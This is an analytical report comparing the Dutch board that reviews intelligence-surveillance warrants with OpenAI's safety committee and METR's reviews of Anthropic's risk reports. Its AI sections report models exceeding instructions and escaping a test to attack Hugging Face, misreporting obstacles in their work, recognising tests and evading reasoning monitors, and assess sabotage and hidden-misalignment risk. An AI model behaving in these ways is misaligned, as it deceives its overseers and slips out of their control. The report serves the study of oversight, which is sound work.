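The most common reason for refusal in both years was that the intrusion was out of proportion to the goal. In 2025 this played a part in more than half of the refusals. Poor targeting came second and lack of necessity third. Requests for surveillance of "non-targets", people or companies that pose no threat themselves but may have information about someone who does, caused particular trouble. The board allows this surveillance in some circumstances, but not on the scale the agencies would like. Requests for long-term operations to gain access to bulk data, which can expose the personal information of very many people, also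 caused particular trouble.

TIB also judged that more than a quarter of AIVD's refusals in 2025, and about 15% of MIVD's, were avoidable. Staff had left out required information, described a method incompletely, or not said what earlier surveillance had produced. TIB partly blames policy choices, mainly at AIVD, that reduced internal legal checks on requests. Outsiders can rarely see why a refusal rate rose, but in this case AIVD did less to review its own work and more of its mistakes reached TIB.

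After about 70% of refusals, the agency submitted a new version, often with a narrower scope, and the board approved it. The agencies dropped the other 60 requests or failed to get them approved on a second attempt. That is about one request a week, or 1.3% of the total, that the board considered unlawful and never approved. AIVD's were more often for new investigations of criminal networks, while MIVD's were more often renewals of traditional intelligence work.

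In an emergency, agencies can act before the board approves, with the minister's oral permission. They did so in 2.9% of cases in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. The board found that the emergency procedure was not justified in four of the 2025 cases, but it only recorded this and imposed no penalty.

### The temporary law of 2024

The Dutch agencies and their ministers complained that prior approval was too rigid for investigations of foreign state hackers. Hackers can move to a new server within hours, and an agency that has to describe every target and technical step in advance may lose track of them. The government responded with a temporary law for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes.

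Bert Hubert, the software developer who held the board's technical seat, resigned in 2022 over the draft law, objecting that it would remove much of the prior review the board existed to carry out. Parliament still passed the law, and it took effect on 1 July 2024.

For several powers, the law ended the board's binding review in advance. On some points another body, the Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD), now supervises operations during and after the fact, with binding powers. A good argument for this is that a supervisor watching an operation sees what the agency does, while a board ruling beforehand sees only a plan. But by the time a supervisor steps in, the agency may already have read the data. However, the law also gave the board a legal basis to review in advance the collection of live phone and internet traffic data.

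So far the law has had a limited effect on the board's caseload. In 2025 the agencies used it in 70 requests, or 1.5% of the total. The board refused three, all from MIVD, the military agency. In one of them MIVD asked to hack a system without describing the specific technical risks. Because the board already knew of such risks, it noticed the omission and refused the request on that ground. This is one of the few recorded cases in which a reviewer caught an omission in an application.

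The law also lets ministers appeal against the board's refusals to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. As in the United States, nobody can appeal against an approval. The defence minister has appealed once. In May 2025 the court found that the board had misunderstood both the scope of the permission and how the agency planned to reduce the data. It annulled the refusal and ordered the board to decide again.

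The board (TIB) used to write refusals mainly to tell the agency what was wrong. Because of one appeal, it now has to set out every legal point in full, including those that raised no difficulty, in case a court reads the decision. The board complains that this takes up much of a small organisation's time and has delayed decisions in some operations. The ministers' first review of the law, *Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2025), relied on an assessment by the two agencies themselves, with comments from the board and the CTIVD attached.

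### Why the Dutch board refuses more

In 2024 the Dutch refusal rate was about twenty times the British rate. Both countries require a minister or senior official to approve a request before the independent reviewer sees it, so that requirement can't explain the gap.

Part of the gap in refusal rates comes from how cases are counted. A British judge who finds a request incomplete can ask for more information, and if the reply is good enough, the case counts as an approval. If the judges had refused all 93 such requests in 2024, their refusal rate would have been 1.5%, and the Dutch rate would have been only about two and a half times as high. But this adjustment narrows the gap too much, because the Dutch board can also ask questions before it rules. A stricter comparison counts only the Dutch requests that never succeeded. These made up 1.3% of requests in 2025, which is still seven times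 the British refusal rate for 2024, even though the British figure includes any refusals that the applicant later put right.

Without the avoidable refusals caused by careless drafting, the Dutch refusal rate for 2025 would have been about 3.5%, close to the previous year's figure. Careless drafting may therefore explain most of the recent rise, but most of the gap with Britain would remain without it.

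The law probably explains more of the difference. Dutch reviewers must check that an operation is as targeted as possible and that no milder method would work. British judges consider similar points, but as part of reviewing the minister's judgement. The mix of requests also differs. The British total includes police investigations of serious crime, where the suspect is usually known and the case for a warrant may be simpler. The Dutch total covers only the intelligence agencies and counts long operations again every three months. If renewals are easier to approve, counting them lowers the Dutch rejection rate and makes the difference between the countries look smaller.

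Stricter review is probably also part of the explanation, and the best evidence is how the reviewers treated bulk powers. British judges approved all 80 bulk warrants for interception, hacking and communications data in 2024, while the Dutch board repeatedly refused operations meant to collect bulk data because the agencies had not justified intruding on so many people. The comparison is imperfect because British bulk warrants are few and often long established. But better drafting would not resolve a disagreement of principle about how much intrusion is acceptable.

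The Dutch board's higher refusal rate does not show that it makes fewer mistakes. Its most common objection is lack of proportionality, which a reviewer can raise while accepting everything the agency has said. The only Dutch refusal tested in court failed because the board had rejected a different operation from the one the minister had in mind.

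## OpenAI's safety committee and its power to delay a model

A statute gives the British and Dutch reviewers the power to refuse a request. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets its power from the board of a nonprofit and from agreements with two state attorneys general. It can delay or halt a model release that management wants. Its chair has testified that the SSC formally asked for a delay twice, but OpenAI publishes no record of the committee's decisions.

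### From test results to a release

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company rates models on three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI development. Each has a High and a Critical threshold.

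A release decision passes through four groups. Staff test the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across OpenAI, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. Management approves or rejects the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees these decisions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

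The staff, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and management all work for OpenAI, so the process is self-review until it reaches the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). They correspond to the agent, the Justice Department lawyer and the Attorney General in the FISA process, and the SSC corresponds to the court. But a wiretap normally needs the court's approval, whereas the SSC's "oversight" could mean either that every release needs its consent or only that it may step in. In the second case, the committee can approve a release by doing nothing.

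### From adviser to overseer

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company had begun training a new frontier model. Four of the nine original members were directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The other five were the company's chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security (OpenAI, 2024). Six members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company whose models they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

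As a result of that review, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced in September that the SSC would become independent, with Zico Kolter, head of the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman and the five employees were no longer listed. Management would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee and the full board could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their safety concerns.

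The change removed the most obvious conflict of interest, since Altman no longer helped review his own decisions. But the committee still relied on management's briefings. It had also reviewed the safety tests for OpenAI's o1 model before the change was announced, presumably while Altman was a member.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, by the count of Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed it. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) presented them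 as ensuring that OpenAI would prioritise safety. Several concern the SSC:

- The SSC belongs to the Foundation's board and oversees safety and security at the company.
- It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.
- Its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but may observe meetings of the company's board.
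- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

Another concession requires the company's own directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security matters. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests, whereas directors of an ordinary company could weigh the cost of a delay against the danger of a release.

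This duty is hard to enforce because it applies to the directors' reasons, which outsiders can't observe. A director worried about losing customers to a rival could argue that releasing a useful model early serves humanity, and so could a director who sincerely believed it. The mission also sets no level of risk at which a release becomes unacceptable, whereas a FISA court judge has to make specific findings.

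Outsiders also do not know exactly what the SSC can veto. OpenAI has not published the contract, the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, or its own interpretation of "safety and security". The committee can clearly halt a release, but it is less clear whether it could stop a training run or a risky internal test.

### Two formal delays

The best evidence of how the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. He said the committee had "sort of formally requested" a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before its final review of a model had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

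If the testimony is right, the committee is more than ceremonial. The pattern resembles the British warrant record, in which judges ask for more information far more often than they refuse. But Not For Private Gain points out that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. Waiting two days for a missing test result and waiting two months for new safeguards would each count as one delay. Management may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee has asked only for things management was willing to give.

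### An approval rate with missing numbers

The system cards, or safety reports, that OpenAI publishes with its models allow a crude estimate of the committee's approval rate. Between September 2024 and Kolter's testimony, the company released at least seven main models or groups of models: o1, o3 and o4-mini (which shared a system card), GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. If the two formal delays affected two of these, the committee let the other five through without a formal delay, a rate of 71%.

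Adding coding variants, the Sora 2 video model and smaller updates brings the total to at least 15 and the rate to 87%. The rate is 100% if only the final outcome matters, because OpenAI released everything on the list. The 100% figure has the same flaw as the Justice Department's count of final surveillance applications, which leaves out refused drafts.

For a more useful rate, OpenAI would have to disclose:

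1. how many models management submitted to the committee, and whether each one needed its approval
2. which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what OpenAI changed before releasing them
3. how many other releases slipped because the committee asked for information
4. how many models staff or management dropped before the committee had to decide

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In one publicly known case, OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra for the time being. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the concerns behind the delay came from OpenAI's own researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence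 is useful in a model that works alone for hours, but it may also lead the model to look for ways around a restriction.

NPR's report does not mention the SSC. On the public evidence, staff and management stopped the model themselves, but the committee may have asked for the delay in private, or management may have expected it to object. When the government withdraws a surveillance application before a ruling, the reason is similarly unclear. The judge may have signalled a refusal, or the government's lawyers may have changed their minds. In either case, the judge does not have to refuse the application.

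Clarke's argument about why applicants hold back weak requests suggests that the SSC could deserve some credit even if it took no action. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. It had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The committee's influence cannot be separated from these other reasons.

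The case shows that a company will sometimes hold back a model it has already paid to train. OpenAI also gave the public a name, a date and a general reason, which is more than the US government gives when it drops a surveillance request. But OpenAI did not give outsiders a way to check the decision. The system cards on its *Deployment safety* page cover models it has deployed, including GPT-6.1 Terra from the same series, and a shelved model would not normally get one.

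### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Under the 2024 arrangements, management should have briefed the SSC on the safety tests, but the committee's part in the decision is not publicly known.

More is known about the work of one outside tester, the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how it received access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. It had tested an early version that lacked the separate filters that normally screen biological requests, and that version rarely refused to help evade biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a second line of defence.

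SecureBio delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. If the SSC waited for the report, its part-time members had a weekend and a day or two to consider it.

OpenAI knew of several weaknesses when it released the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The model meets the Critical threshold for cyberattacks and is the first OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

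OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised the company for admitting the self-improvement rating but did not expect the safeguards to be enough in the situations that mattered most.

OpenAI has described only in general terms the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. The standard may be that a new model must be roughly as well aligned as the last one released. That would fit OpenAI's decisions to reject one model and release the next, but it would be a weak standard for a more capable model, because the same tendency to exceed instructions can do more damage when the model is better at hacking. It would also make it easier for OpenAI to accept a weakness it had accepted before. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the results that led to both decisions.

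### Part-time members without known staff

The SSC's members serve part-time, as the FISA court's judges do, but the judges have their own staff lawyers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the SSC has dedicated staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and by September it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

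OpenAI has held since 2024 that the SSC benefits from regular contact with the company's safety teams. The teams understand the tests, but they work for the management whose decisions the committee is supposed to check. If they miss a problem, or management leaves it out of a briefing, the committee has no known staff of its own to find it. Many senior officials who reviewed the FBI's surveillance applications had the same difficulty.

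According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed.

### Overlapping boards

At the start of September 2026, all of the Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of the six, D'Angelo, was a founding member of the SSC and runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer.

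The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano filled that role on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the SSC. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's centre for AI standards, where he is to recuse himself from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

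Christiano's views make it hard to dismiss his appointment as a way of keeping the committee quiet. That day, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also thought the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard the SSC's unpublished decisions do not meet.

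Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The balance is better on the SSC, where two of the five members now serve only the Foundation, assuming the other members named in 2024 are still there. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreements, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

### Rules rewritten as models reached them

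OpenAI last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and committed to reviewing it at least once a year. It left the safeguards for Critical models to a later version, which it planned to write before any model reached that level. Its models' cyber abilities then improved faster than OpenAI updated the framework.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March | OpenAI publishes the system card for GPT-5.4, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability |
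| July | It releases GPT-5.6, which it treats as High but not Critical |
| 7 August | It announces that its next model, Astra, may be Critical |
| 18 August | It says that it is rewriting the framework and has paused some training |
| 28 August | It restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is Critical |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: Astra's abilities, and an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The company had paused one kind of training for about two weeks. It also required a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which used about 20% more computing, Constantin reported.

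The coalition Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have written down beforehand. The coalition said OpenAI rated Astra as Critical without first updating the framework to state what a Critical model required.

OpenAI's approach has some merit, because it is hard to specify safeguards for abilities that no model has yet, and the new rules were stricter than the old ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists tighter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment check that can block a model before staff use it. The company also reported that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many alerts for more serious misbehaviour as an earlier model in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But it admitted that Astra was harder to monitor.

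OpenAI was still writing the rules and also trying to release the model they applied to, with only weeks between the two. An independent committee could help most in this situation. When OpenAI announced the SSC's independence in 2024, it also promised that the committee would approve a new safety framework with clear criteria for launches. It is not publicly known whether the SSC approved the safeguards for Astra, or whether it could have insisted on a finished framework first.

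### A second framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published another set of rules, its Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework.

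The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as overlapping with the Preparedness Framework, but that does not explain the missing tiers. The Midas Project also noted that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so ratings made under it could not supply a tier for that risk.

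Having two frameworks also weakens the release process. According to Not For Private Gain's comparison, the legally binding framework does not make the SAG responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, and it applies mostly to external releases. OpenAI could therefore skip the SAG, or change its role, without obviously breaking the rules that California can enforce.

OpenAI has meanwhile proposed checks at an earlier stage. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain frontier training runs, though it called a full safety case an aspiration for now. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release, and the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It has also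 begun to let outside assessors work inside the company.

An earlier check would fill a gap, because both of the SSC's formal requests concerned delaying models, and a model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. But OpenAI would still write the rules, and the SSC would add an independent judgement only if it received the safety documents before training continued and could stop it.

### The annual report

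The agreements require the company to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025, so the first report should have appeared by about the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one by September, and it seems not to have done so by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to state when the SSC had used its powers, how it had learned of safety incidents, and what staff and money it had. These answers would supply several of the numbers that the approval rate leaves out.

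California is now trying to get information from OpenAI in court. The state sued the company and the Foundation on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. A year earlier, the same office negotiated the SSC's powers and the right to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. It now alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

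## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes far more than OpenAI does about why it considers its models safe enough to use. It issues a risk report every few months and has let METR read nonpublic material. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of these reports or parts of them. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but often found the evidence for that conclusion weak. METR cannot stop a release, and Anthropic's own board does not normally vote on one.

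### Who decides at Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans to develop or deploy models can go ahead.

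The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the decision afterwards. The Trust's members are outsiders, and its rules are meant to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic. The company created the Trust to elect a majority of the directors, so it can pressure management in the long run. But OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can order a delay.

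The board and the Trust must both approve a report if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead largely because its rivals' models would pose much of that risk anyway. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis. Requiring their approval is sensible here because a company under commercial pressure will find the argument very tempting. However, the requirement applies only if the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, and the RSO interprets the policy. Similarly, a FISA court judge decides whether a request is novel enough to need an amicus.

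The RSO has several other jobs that are in some tension with each other, including proposing changes to the policy and receiving reports that colleagues have broken it. Staff can instead report violations to at least one other executive, and can take a complaint about the RSO to a board member. At the FBI, only two people had to check a whole surveillance application against its file. Anthropic shares each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, so an engineer who knows that a safeguard has failed may well notice a false claim in the report that it works.

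### What earlier versions promised

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability, which implied that the company would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did.

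Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic's reason for changing its old commitments is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the old commitments among the company's failings. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

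OpenAI's trouble writing safeguards for Critical models shows that flexibility has some value. But the old promise let outsiders check whether the safeguards existed when a model reached the threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic mainly owes the public an explanation, which can be thorough even when the risk is too high.

### What a risk report contains

For each threat, Anthropic describes what its models can do, how they behave, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risk. A system card contains some of the same information, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the risk reports also give the reasons for continuing.

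Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would have some chance of preventing a catastrophe if a model did have harmful aims. The last claim is the weakest, since Anthropic calls prevention only "somewhat likely" for hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment.

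Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with each new model. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of the risks. For a model it uses only internally, it has 30 days to publish that analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. So a risk report usually covers models already in use. This makes the reviewer's job less like that of a warrant judge, who rules before surveillance begins, and more like that of the British inspectors who visit agencies afterwards.

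METR also does some work before releases. It had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, but based its preliminary assessment mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, all supplied by Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

### The pilot report and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic tried out the format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the chance that models the company had already deployed would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might, for instance, hide flaws in code or corrupt its successors' training data. The report called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

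For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without redactions, received written answers and spoke to staff. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low and found the redactions justified on balance. Its main objection was that Anthropic's tests might not detect a model that acted on bad aims by a kind of instinct, without working through them in its written reasoning. The exchange led to several revisions of both the report and the review.

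The next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6, which had been publicly available for weeks. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of its risk report. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and add little to the public's understanding, though it thought the company could safely have published part of one.

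METR had two major objections to the evidence. The first was that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic had found no sign of dangerous goals and argued that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. That finding is reassuring only if the argument is correct, and METR rated itself "uncertain" about the argument. The second was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees.

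Anthropic's private answers changed METR's mind on some points. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had checked those by hand and found that they looked no worse than the rest, so METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted flaws in an experiment on covert sabotage, and said the model was probably less capable of it than Anthropic had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

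METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That inference is reasonable, but a reviewer can make it only after the release.

### A conclusion without enough support

METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The concern is that AI could take over scientific work and speed it up faster than society could cope with. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

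The main evidence was again a staff survey. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and cited its own research showing that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before automating all of it.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, which can matter in a small survey. A reader of the published summary could not have caught this mistake. It resembles the errors that auditors found in the FBI's surveillance applications.

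METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests, and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any major field, suggested that the model was not capable enough. Anthropic planned changes to the text in response. METR assessed those too, but the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reached the same verdict on how well the report supported its conclusion.

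### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report.

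On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who called it relatively lightweight because they had used only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

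The internal version contained examples, left out of the public one by Anthropic, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, by contrast, the redacted passages had made little difference to METR's conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut parts of it, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

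METR examined the section on automated research separately, with much more access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The public report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

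METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing methods for faster AI research could create the danger under review. But the redactions also mean the public has to take METR's word for its conclusion, much as it takes the word of a FISA court judge.

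The figure also helps determine whether an outside review is compulsory. Anthropic's policy requires one if the Trust requests it, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model. A model can qualify as highly capable by helping to double the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic decides whether it has. A company that wanted to avoid review could therefore estimate a 1.9-fold speedup instead of 2.1-fold, and only a request from the Trust would then make a review compulsory. In this case Anthropic had invited METR to do a review anyway.

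### Do the revisions count as modifications?

Outside review clearly changed some of what Anthropic wrote. The FISA court also regularly sends drafts back, and it modified 32% of wiretap and search requests in 2025. The table lists what is publicly known about METR's reviews.

| Review | METR's view of the risk | Main criticism | Known change to Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Low | Tests might miss bad aims that the model does not write down | Several revisions before publication |
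| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible | The model might recognise tests; weak evidence about its limits | Revised version sent to METR |
| May 2026 | Very low | The report did not support its conclusion | Planned changes sent to METR |
| October 2026 | Probably low | Methods might not detect a higher risk | None known |
| November 2026 | Low | The models may have crossed a warning threshold | None known |

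None of these changes would count as a modification under the US courts' definition, because Anthropic's reports correspond to the application, not the order. None of METR's reviews is known to have delayed a deployment or added a condition to one. Amodei has listed a delay to the Mythos model among the costly steps Anthropic took for safety, but no public information connects that delay with METR.

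Judge Walton's 2013 count included changes to the information in an application. By that broader measure, three of METR's five reviews produced a change, but such changes can be small, as the March revision shows. METR rated 15 of Anthropic's claims and found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight. After Anthropic rewrote the report, the updated version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* still found significant problems with seven. The improved claim concerned whether Anthropic's training was likely to produce dangerous goals. The revision improved the argument for Opus 4.6's safety but did not change the model.

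Better arguments can still improve later decisions. In May, METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would give earlier warning of automated research, and by August the private report contained at least one such indicator. METR's advice may have helped, though Anthropic had its own reasons to track the speed of its research.

METR's 100% agreement rate is as hard to interpret as the court's approval rate. METR gave reasons for agreeing beyond the case Anthropic made. In March it cited weeks without a major incident, in May its own tests, and in October the models' limited abilities. These reasons all weaken as models improve. A more capable model, for example, could do serious damage before anyone had weeks of experience with it.

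Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The charge of closeness is hard to reconcile with the May and October reviews, in which METR publicly criticised a report whose conclusion it shared. The point about authority is stronger, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's October criticism and chose not to.

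### The Trust's power to request a review

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have given METR a stronger position as a reviewer. Since 29 April 2026, the Trust has been able to require an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026).

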